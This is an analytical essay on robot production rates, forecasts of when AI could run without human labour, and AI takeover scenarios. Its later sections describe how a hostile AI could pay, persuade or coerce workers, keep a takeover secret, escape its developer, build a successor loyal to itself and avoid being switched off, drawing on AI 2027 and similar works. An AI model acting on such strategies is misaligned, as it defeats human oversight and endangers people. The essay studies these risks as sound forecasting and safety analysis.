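Building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine if money is no object. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

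Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030 they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer production expands aggressively. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. History suggests slightly higher numbers. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter-plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and similar accelerations would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. But robot companies would lack the power that wartime governments had to make car factories produce weapons.

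At 10 million a year, it would take three years to make 30 million robots, a number in the range of Cotra's guess for how many people AI needs now. A robot that worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed would do roughly one person's work, so comparing robots to people one for one is plausible, but it is optimistic about the robots' skill. The jump in demand assumes robots that can do most manual jobs by the end of 2027, and the factory trials so far give little reason to expect them that soon.

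The study also assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers do all this. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If the robots could do the work, less than a week's production could replace all of these people. The much larger workforce that makes the motors, metal and electricity would take longer to replace.

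### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, focuses on a possibility that Denain and Rivière mostly set aside, which is that robots would speed up their own production. Forethought uses "industrial explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It expects this loop to start later than a similar one in AI research and to go more slowly at first, because companies can copy software immediately but have to build every robot. The paper divides the process into three stages.

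In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving each person advice in real time. Forethought thinks this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers might become twice as productive, organisations might become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people lost their office jobs. These estimates partly come from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones. They may be too high, since the best firms probably also have better machines, which advice alone would not provide. AI would become much more powerful in the physical world during this stage, but it would still depend on people as much as before.

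In the second stage, robots and other machines take over all physical work, including making more robots. A large network of factories would make these machines together, with each factory producing parts for machines that others needed, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Their size lets them reproduce much faster.

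Forethought estimates that at the start of the second stage the number of robots would double in about a year. One of its two methods asks how long a robot would take to earn its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and one as good as the most productive workers would do twice as much again:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

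If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

Forethought recognises that this is too fast. The $100,000 includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because companies spread that cost over about ten years of production. If the robot population doubles every *T* years, the number of factories must too, and each factory has only *T* years to pay for itself. The factory's contribution to the price of a robot therefore rises by a factor of 10/*T*.

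In the extreme case where the factory accounts for the whole $100,000 price, each robot costs $1,000,000 ÷ *T* and earns $240,000 × *T* before the next doubling. Cost and earnings are equal when *T* is about two years, or about 15 months if factories account for only 30% of the price.

Building quickly also costs more than building slowly. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could change the economy, includes "adjustment costs" for this reason. A five-month doubling would leave only weeks to build each factory, which nobody can do with current technology. With both corrections, Forethought's estimate rises to between one and two years.

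Forethought then halves its estimate because AI could replace human planning and design, which might account for half of a robot's cost. This is too generous, because faster growth gives factories less time to pay for themselves, which cancels part of the saving. Halving all the costs shortens the doubling time from about 24 months to 17 in the extreme case above, and from 15 months to 10 in the 30% case. Forethought's final figure of about a year or less is still possible, but only near the favourable end of the range.

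The assumption about productivity matters more than any of these corrections. Today's robots typically take at least three times as long as people to do the same task. At a third of human speed, a robot that never stopped would do the work of one ordinary worker and bring in $40,000 a year. That income would take 30 months to cover the robot's cost, not counting any new factories.

Forethought gives more weight to its other method, which compares what factories produce with what they are worth. It reports that American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. "Billion" must be a slip for "trillion", because ASML alone spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025. The mistake makes no difference to the ratio:

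5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If factories made nothing but more factories and machines, they would therefore take about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. (Forethought's summary table inverts this division and the one for robots, but the text gives them correctly.) Forethought then allows for AI making production two to four times as efficient, a guess that again brings the estimate to a year or less. The calculation also assumes that a biscuit factory could make machine tools just as productively.

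Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix with the calculations concludes with "a few years". A fair summary is one to a few years, assuming robots can already do every physical job as well as people. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Robot numbers would grow faster over time, because products usually become cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. When robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Forethought thinks the cost would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. It bases this mainly on other industries, since the only estimate it cites for robots comes from an investment firm that published no raw data.

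Suppose the number of robots doubles in the first year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months, so there would be 512 times as many robots in a little over five years. If the pattern continued, growth would hit physical limits within six years. With Forethought's full range, this would take between two and ten years, so small changes in the learning rate, which is uncertain, greatly affect the timing.

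Forethought uses biology to estimate the maximum speed at which robots could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so physics evidently allows fairly complex machines to reproduce that fast. Sunlight would eventually limit the number of robots, but 5% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids that each used as much power as a human body.

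### Replacing worn-out robots

Neither of Forethought's methods includes robots wearing out. A robot population grows only if it builds robots faster than it loses them. Let *b* be the number of new robots that each robot builds per year, on average, and let *L* be a robot's average working life in years. If robots fail at random, a population of *N* robots loses *N*/*L* of them per year, so:

growth rate = *b* − 1/*L*

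doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (*b* − 1/*L*), where ln 2 ≈ 0.69

To double in one year, the population needs a growth rate of 0.69. If robots last one year on average, it must also replace its whole stock every year. Each robot therefore has to build 0.69 + 1 ≈ 1.7 new ones per year. (If every robot lasted exactly a year instead of failing at random, the figure would be about 1.4.)

The table shows how much a robot's working life matters. The last column gives the largest robot population that steady production of 10 million robots a year could maintain, which is 10 million × *L*.

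| Average working life | New robots per robot per year, to stay level | New robots per robot per year, to double | Robots that 10 million a year could maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 53 | 190,000 |
| Three months | 4 | 4.7 | 2.5 million |
| One year | 1 | 1.7 | 10 million |
| Five years | 0.2 | 0.9 | 50 million |
| Ten years | 0.1 | 0.8 | 100 million |

This is why Lee worries about durability as well as cost. He told Cotra that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand bodies, it could use humanoids that broke down once a week and keep repairing or replacing them. Replacing them all would take about 52,000 robots a year, which is three times the world's production in 2025 but easily within the limit that reducers impose. Replacing 30 million bodies at the same rate would take more than 1.5 billion robots a year. Repair would be much cheaper than replacement, but it would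 also take labour, some of it from robots that would soon break down themselves.

Wear also changes what Forethought's estimate implies. If a robot needs a year to earn its own cost, *b* is 1. Robots that lasted five years would then double in number in about ten months, because the new ones would start building before the year was over, but robots that lasted only one year would never increase in number.

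Some robots would have to maintain the AI population instead of building more robots, which would slow growth. If 30% of them ran the power stations, data centres and chip factories, *b* would fall to 0.7, and the doubling time with a five-year life would rise from ten months to about 17 months.

The factory trials are too short to show which row of the table is realistic. Figure's 1,250 hours at BMW are only about two months of work at 20 hours a day, yet that was enough to reveal a weak forearm. Industrial equipment can last for decades if people service it, as ASML's machines do, so a long working life may be possible for robots too. But no one has yet demonstrated it in humanoids doing hard physical work, and without people, robots would have to do the servicing as well.

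Other machines would have to multiply along with the robots. Forethought acknowledges that a single type of machine that was slow to improve could hold back the rest. For an AI population, a likely candidate is the lithography machine. Even with thousands of suppliers, ASML sold only 535 machines in 2025, including some that measure and inspect chips rather than print them. If robots doubled every year but these machines took five years to double, the AI population would soon have far more robots than its chips could control.

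## Forecasts and why experts disagree

Estimates of how fast robots could multiply assume robots that can already do a technician's work. Forecasts of when such robots will exist, and when there will be enough of them, differ by decades.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee gave this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

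The two forecasts are closer on software. According to Cotra, Lee said on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but that they wouldn't have enough robot bodies. Lee also thinks AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through earpieces at least a decade before robots could affordably replace those people. Most of the gap between the forecasts therefore comes from the physical side.

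### Dates for the milestones

In April 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy, where machines alone make some progress, within a couple of years. In Planned Obsolescence, she allowed another couple of years for parity and at most one more for supremacy. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an investor update from a company that makes AI research tools, puts her forecast for parity at early 2030, which would mean supremacy by about early 2031.

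An AI population cannot be self-sufficient until AI production reaches at least adequacy. Cotra's January forecast therefore implies that production adequacy is more likely than not by early 2036, about five years after supremacy in research.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a similar timetable. Elicit puts his date for research parity at early 2031. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, an automated summary of one of his posts, lists late 2034 for parity in "AI Stack + Conflict", which seems to mean the production chain and military power combined. Elicit itself suggests the whole production chain might be automated in perhaps 2032.

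All three expect physical production to follow research within about two to five years, while Lee expects it to take decades. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's work and Elicit explicitly relies on the other two.

### Driverless cars as a comparison

Lee bases his forecast largely on his reporting about driverless cars and delivery robots, which taught him that physical machines always take longer than people expect. Waymo's cars now work, but he thinks the company will need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

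Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss a general version of this argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, holds that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Cotra says this could happen because developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures, and because people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

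The second limit matters less in a chip factory than on a public road, because a factory has no pedestrians and its owner decides what to risk. Cotra also points out that the AI industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business, and that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate. The first limit still applies, since the effects of a wrong setting in a chip factory may not show up for weeks.

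Cotra thinks weak software was the main thing holding back driverless cars. If so, their history mostly shows how slowly the AI of the 2010s learned to drive, and more capable systems could learn other jobs much faster. But Waymo has solved most of the software problem and still faces years of expansion, which it would have faced even with better software. Driverless cars therefore seem a reasonable guide to how long robots will take to spread once they work, but not to how long they will take to start working.

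Older technologies also spread slowly. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. AI production might change faster, because a few companies control many of its most important steps and would not have to persuade millions of households. This applies less to the power grid and mines, which have many more owners.

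### From a prototype to a hundred million robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. This sounds slow, but going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13.3 doublings:

- In 10 years: 120 months ÷ 13.3 ≈ 9 months per doubling
- In 20 years: 240 months ÷ 13.3 ≈ 18 months per doubling

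Forethought, which is much more optimistic about robots, estimates that the number of robots would at first take one to a few years to double. Lee's range is therefore quite fast by comparison, and differences over factory construction don't explain most of his disagreement with Cotra. Their disagreement depends more on when the 10 to 20 years begin and how many robots an AI population needs.

Cotra's forecast also leaves little time to build robots. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2031, four years later than Denain and Rivière suppose, there might be 10 to 20 million humanoids by early 2036. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of workers today, so that would barely be enough. Production might grow faster after a later start, because the industry would already be larger. Even so, robots would probably have to become this capable by about 2031 for the forecast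 to hold, unless AI systems could manage with far fewer robots or found another route, such as engineered biology.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth and falling costs would then be very predictable. He thinks progress on durability is much harder to predict, as Waymo's progress on rare errors was.

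Very capable AI might speed up that progress, and Cotra says her ten-year forecast depends on big increases in general intelligence and on companies automating software and physical work in parallel. To turn Lee's 50 years into ten, AI would have to remove 80% of the delay. Whether it could depends on how much of the delay comes from slow thinking and how much from running machines until they break, building factories and waiting for permits. Lee's median presumably already allows for some help from AI. Neither has published a breakdown of the delay, which would be more useful than another overall date.

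### Surveys and prediction markets

Surveys reach many more people, but their questions often leave out physical work.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be fully automated. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible.

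A reply in the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that the surveyed researchers probably hadn't thought about the question very carefully. This seems likely, since they gave quite different forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability. The reply also notes that they gave a 25% chance that AI would do all tasks better than people by 2032, so many of them took early dates seriously.

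*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Its question covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, but it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every one of them. An essay from Epoch AI also leaves out physical work. Its author expects that fully automating remote work will take about 20 years and contrasts this with two more extreme views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought transformative AI might be more than a century away.

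The forecasting site Metaculus includes one physical test, assembling a complicated model car from instructions, in its question about the first general AI system. In April 2026, Metaculus and Epoch AI released a set of robotics questions. Forecasts on those questions should be more relevant to self-sufficiency than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

| Forecast | What must happen | Is physical work included? | Median or central date |
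|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2026 | A self-sufficient AI population exists | Yes, and the robots must be in place | By early 2036 |
| Lee, 2026 | The same | Yes, and the robots must be in place | About 2076 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation can be automated | Yes | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in mainly non-physical jobs | No | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
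| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | One assembly task | October 2032 |

The choice of respondents seems to affect forecasts at least as much as the question does. Metaculus users' date for a system that can assemble a model car is about 15 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute respondents' date for one that needs no body. If definitions explained most of the disagreement, the question that includes physical work would have the later date. None of the surveys included a question about whether AI could survive without people, so they give only indirect evidence about whether Cotra or Lee is right.

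### Too slow in mathematics

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The forecasters predicted that the best score would be 12.7% in June 2022 and would not pass 50% until 2025. The actual best score reached 50.3% in June 2022.

Later forecasts for much harder mathematics had similar problems. Epoch AI had thought some of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems might take decades, but AI systems solved the last of the Tier 4 problems 14 months after the launch. Claude translated Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean less than five months after Buzzard laughed at the idea that AI would help. In *AI in 2040*, even Sevilla and Edelman, who argue that people should expect wild changes by default, debated whether AI would solve the Riemann Hypothesis within five years. Alpöge and Claude solved it within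 that time, though Alpöge supplied some of the main ideas.

Programming forecasts have also been too slow. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours only at the end of 2026. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.5 hours in February, a noisy result that METR later revised to about 12. Time horizons were doubling every three or four months, so one more doubling would have brought them to 24 hours by about June. METR's tasks are too short to confirm whether this happened. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra suggests that one reason for such errors is that people can usually split very long projects into smaller pieces, so a project that takes years may not be much harder for AI than one that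 takes weeks.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his mind even faster. According to 80,000 Hours, in October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work, but two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, could see no progress in between on the abilities sceptics had said were missing, such as learning continually on the job. More data and computing power had been enough to make the agents useful. This is a good reason to distrust long forecasts based on a list of missing abilities. It applies less to Lee's worries about durability, because training a model on more data won't make a motor last longer.

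### Too fast in robotics

In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In July 2024, he said that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its factories in 2025. In October 2026, the first robots from its new production line still needed training before they could do any productive work. Lee was also too optimistic in about 2020, when he expected Starship's delivery robots to be everywhere soon.

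Musk sells cars and robots, so his forecasts reveal more about his incentives than about how hard robotics is to predict. Lee is a journalist with no such interest, so his mistake is more informative. Still, these failures are well known, so we can't use them to estimate how often robotics forecasts are wrong.

Progress is also likely to differ between the two fields. According to 80,000 Hours, METR and others have found that the amount of feedback on a task seems to be the best predictor of where AI will improve fastest. Greenblatt argues in his post for Redwood Research that easy checking makes training easier, as it has with Lean proofs, and also lets a system find and correct its own mistakes while it works. He thinks the second benefit is especially large. A robot can train in a simulator that gives it feedback, but it may have no quick way to tell whether its repair to a real pump will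 last a month.

Greenblatt had expected AI time horizons on easily checked programming tasks that need no new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's usual tasks. He now thinks they are about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. Partly for this reason, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But he also finds that AI's judgment is improving considerably more slowly. He thinks that at the current rate, AI would need at least several years to match the best researchers at deciding which expensive experiments are worth running.

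Cotra has repeatedly underestimated progress in software, and in 2020 her median date for AI that would transform the economy was around 2050. Lee has overestimated progress in robotics. Both have reasonably learned from those mistakes, which has moved their forecasts further apart. The rapid progress in mathematics is a reason to expect AI to automate research sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about how long robots will take to become durable.

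### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee also discussed what they would watch for over the next two to three years.

| | Would suggest an earlier date | Would suggest a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Better robot hands; rapid growth in humanoid production; machines taking over more of the AI supply chain | No progress in general-purpose robotics; little further automation of the supply chain |
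| Lee | Rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones; faster progress than he expects in their abilities, cost and ease of repair | Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids produced |

Some of this evidence already exists. Physical Intelligence's robots can now follow instructions in kitchens they have never seen, so general-purpose robotics has not stagnated. The recent surge in humanoid production looks like the rapid growth that Lee said would show he was wrong. But few of those robots do useful work yet, so the number that do paid work without regular human help would be a much better measure.

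Evidence about robot repair would show most clearly which of the two forecasts is closer to right. If fleets of humanoids were working for months at a time by 2029, with other robots doing most of the servicing, a median of 50 years would be hard to defend. If people still had to repair the humanoids every week, Cotra's date of 2036 would look much too early, unless AI had found a way to do without robots.

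## Takeover scenarios with and without human labour

Cotra's date of 2036 and Lee's of 2076 are for AI that needs no people. Some kinds of takeover could happen well before AI reaches that point, depending on how many workers it still needs and how easily those workers could refuse.

The table compares three levels of dependence on human labour. It assumes that the AI systems can outmanoeuvre governments, so physical labour is the only obstacle. Cotra guesses that AI systems today would need tens of millions of workers. The middle column shows a weaker milestone that Cotra and Lee discuss, in which AI systems have all the expertise and a small number of people carry out their instructions. In the last column, the AI systems are self-sufficient.

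| | AI needs tens of millions of workers | AI needs a few thousand workers, whom it can direct | AI needs no workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Almost certainly suicidal for the AI | Still suicidal, but the AI could kill most people and spare the workers | Possible |
| Lasting control over living people | Possible, if the AI keeps the workforce going | Easier, because it has fewer people to pay or guard | Possible, and people have little left to resist with |
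| Coup by a small group that controls the AI | Possible, if AI can stand in for the soldiers and officials who might refuse | Easier | Easiest, because the group needs nobody else |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Can begin, as AI takes over office work | Severe, because very few people have labour to withhold | Severe, unless laws or the AI systems themselves protect people |
| What people could still do | Refuse to work, cut the power or bargain, at almost any step of the chain | The few thousand can refuse or bargain; others can try to cut off power and supplies | Cut the power until robots restore it; bargain only with something other than labour, such as control of the chips |

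Only extinction requires the conditions in the last column. A coup leaves some people in charge, so it is not an AI takeover, but most of the population could lose as much power as they would in one.

### Paying, persuading and coercing people

Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical jobs. The AI could pay, persuade or coerce people to keep working. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, as kings did on peasants for food, and this gave the peasants some bargaining power but seldom any control.

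Paying workers is the simplest method. Most people who repair power lines work for managers they rarely meet, and they might not notice if an AI system began making those managers' decisions. Buying special loyalty also gets much cheaper as the number of workers falls. Paying ten million people $100,000 a year would cost $1 trillion, but paying three thousand people $1 million each would cost $3 billion, which a large company could afford.

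A large, scattered workforce is much harder to coerce than a small one, because somebody has to guard the workers. Cotra told Lee that it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides could supply all the labour.

Lee doubts that people would accept a life of following instructions through an earpiece, or at least hopes they wouldn't. There is also a good practical objection to relying on human workers. An AI system has to tell its workers what to do, so they learn something about its plans, and any of them could sabotage the work or go to the police. Suppose that each person who knows the truth has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the secret has a 90% chance of surviving the year. With 3,000, the chance is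 about 5%, and with ten million it is practically zero.

A takeover that uses thousands of workers can stay hidden only if few of them know what they are part of, and few would have to know. Someone wiring a robot factory would see an ordinary commercial project, since plenty of companies want to build such factories anyway. The cameras that let an AI guide unskilled workers would also let it watch them for sabotage.

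If an AI system had official backing, it might not need secrecy. If a worker quit in protest, that would be an ordinary resignation. Each person would lose a salary by leaving and achieve very little alone, so a strike would need organisers, who would need a way to communicate that the AI could not disrupt. The objection is therefore strong against an AI system that has escaped and is hiding, but much weaker against one that governments and companies trust.

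Some forms of refusal would also work faster than others. A few hundred workers at a company like ASML could stop the world's supply of the most advanced lithography machines, but AI systems could keep running on existing chips for years. Cutting the power to a data centre works immediately and takes only a handful of people, but they would have to know that something was wrong and be willing to cut off everyone else who relied on the same computers.

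### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover almost month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which slows down in one ending and keeps racing against a Chinese rival in the other.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI systems have made its progress on algorithms ten times as fast by June 2027. Removing all the human researchers would slow the work by 50% (*H*), and removing the AI systems would slow it by 90% (*M*), so AI research has reached parity but not supremacy on Cotra's scale. By September, people can barely follow what a new system, Agent-4, is doing.

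The company's safety team then finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of ten company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, because the evidence is inconclusive and their Chinese rival is only two months behind. At this point people still run every power station and could switch Agent-4 off, so they have as much leverage as they will ever have.

In the racing ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre, since OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility there. It designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup by the end of 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". So it instead gives officials excellent advice and trades favours until they can hardly imagine working without it. The table shows what happens next.

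| Date in the story | Who does the physical work | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | People | People, in probably the last month when they have a plausible chance of keeping control |
| Mid-2028 | People, as Agent-5 takes over more of the economy | Officials in name, though they almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations |
| End of 2028 | People, whom Agent-5 directs through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and robots; factories make a million new robots a month | The same |
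| Late 2029 | Mostly robots; a few niche industries still sell to the robot economy | Consensus-1, a joint successor to the American and Chinese systems |
| Mid-2030 | Robots | Consensus-1, which kills everyone |

People therefore lose control about two and a half years before they die and a year before robots are common. In the meantime, human workers build the robots that replace them. Governments set up special economic zones for the new factories and waive most regulations there. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high salaries, and Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of construction. Most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories.

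Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the story's co-authors, explains the delay by noting that a hostile AI could move against people once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In the story, Consensus-1 then releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors. The delay fits the RAND team's finding that an AI would have to keep operating after society collapsed.

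A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or 750 times the number of humanoids that factories made in 2025. It also exceeds the 10 million a year that Denain and Rivière considered plausible by the end of 2030, and it comes two years earlier. The comparison is a little unfair, because the story's figure includes robots of every kind and superintelligent systems design its factories, while Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers. Still, the story depends on robots that are useful for almost any job, and nobody has yet built one.

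The total is at least consistent with the date of the killing. If production started at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, factories would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. If robots lasted only a year on average, about 18 million of them would still be working. Both numbers are within Cotra's range for how many workers AI needs today.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think a superintelligent system might be extraordinarily persuasive, but they say the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The change in public opinion is harder to believe. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. A year later, people are losing their jobs to its systems and are happy about it, because Agent-5 manages the transition very well and the government is generous. If the public stayed angry, people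 would be much more likely to refuse to build the factories in 2028, when the AI most needs human workers.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in their 2025 book. An AI system called Sable secretly copies itself out of the company that trained it, acquires money and gets people to work for it, many of whom don't know what they are working for. It later spreads an engineered disease that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to design treatments and need robots to replace the workers who have died, so they give machines more computing power and more physical work.

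Human labour matters at least as much in the book as in *AI 2027*. Sable depends on human helpers at first, and it needs some people to survive until machines can replace them. The two stories differ mainly in why people give up their jobs. In *AI 2027* they are competing with China and enjoying an economic boom, while in the book they are trying to survive a disaster.

The objection about defectors applies more strongly to the book's story, because Sable begins as a fugitive. Its helpers could report it, and its developer would have good reason to shut it down. But Sable needs far fewer people at that stage than Agent-5 does, and most of them would have little to report. Neither story needs robots for the takeover to begin.

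### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its forecast with a proposal, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments use their leverage well and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how this would work. The two countries would find at least 98.5% of all AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They would then raise the permitted level of AI together, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. Those systems would spend years working out how to make more powerful ones safe. Guards would search everyone entering or leaving the data centres, and the network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

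Plan A also has special economic zones full of new factories, but all the countries involved monitor them, and governments negotiate severe limits on robot production. Even so, the plan's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. The human population hardly grows, so machines must do nearly all the extra work.

By the mid-2030s in this hopeful scenario, AI can do most office jobs, so most people have little labour to withhold. Governments pay everyone a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, so people could be extremely rich and still have no way to strike.

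The plan replaces workers' leverage with control over chips. Because the data centres are in known places, each country could destroy the other's, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This could be a stronger check on AI than the threat of workers going on strike, since it works immediately and needs few people. But only governments would control it, so it would not protect citizens from their own government.

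In this scenario, even governments hand over control around 2040. They give AI systems they are confident are safe control of nuclear weapons and other ultimate powers, while human leaders continue to make everyday policy. Such an AI system could refuse to help with a coup. But if the governments were wrong about its safety, nobody would have enough leverage left to correct the mistake.

### Coups that need fewer people

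People could also lose power to AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. Astral Codex Ten predicts that if the developers in *AI 2027* made AI obedient, a few dozen technology executives and American officials would end up in charge. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes a more extreme version from Plan A, in which one person controls the world's only army of superintelligent systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans."

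Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers to obey illegal orders and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI could remove this check in three ways:

1. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader.
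2. Developers could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army and government later adopt.
3. A small group could get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

None of these takeover scenarios requires self-sufficient AI. After a successful coup, most miners and electricians would probably go back to work, as they usually do. The plotters need to replace only the people whose refusal could stop them, and this might take less advanced robots than running a power station would. Drones can threaten a crowd without hands, and factories already make about a thousand times as many drones as humanoids. But people still have to charge, arm and repair military drones, and drones alone are not enough to govern a city.

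Robots that belong to the public might not help the public either, because whoever controlled their software updates could turn them against their owners. In a paper for policymakers, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". RAND nevertheless expects the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

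A coup of the third kind also depends on how far ahead one group gets. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, about 40% of them from leading AI companies, how long a lead a company would have when it fully automated its research. The typical answer was three months, and they thought the company would give up only one of those months to work more safely. A show of hands is weak evidence, but if automated research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be equal to 30 months of ordinary progress.

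### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that needs neither a coup nor a hostile AI. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI systems become cheaper or better in most of these roles.
3. Organisations that rely on AI outcompete those that keep using people.
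4. Governments and companies therefore need people less, and have less reason to consider what they want.
5. The losses reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer employ many voters can still lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws make it harder for people to regain influence.

This process has no single moment when people would clearly need to resist. Each company that replaces its staff is making an ordinary business decision, and a country that refused to follow might fall behind its rivals. A general strike would work best at the beginning, but few people would see a reason for one then.

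One objection is that people without jobs can still have power. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in democracies pay close attention to them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still need most adults to work and still staff their armies and civil services with people. It is unclear how long elections would constrain a government that could collect taxes, run its offices and put down protests without its citizens' help.

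Oil-rich countries are the nearest existing comparison, since their governments can get much of their income without taxing workers. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous public services and give citizens little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive the loss of an economic reason for them, at least for decades. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need people for those jobs either.

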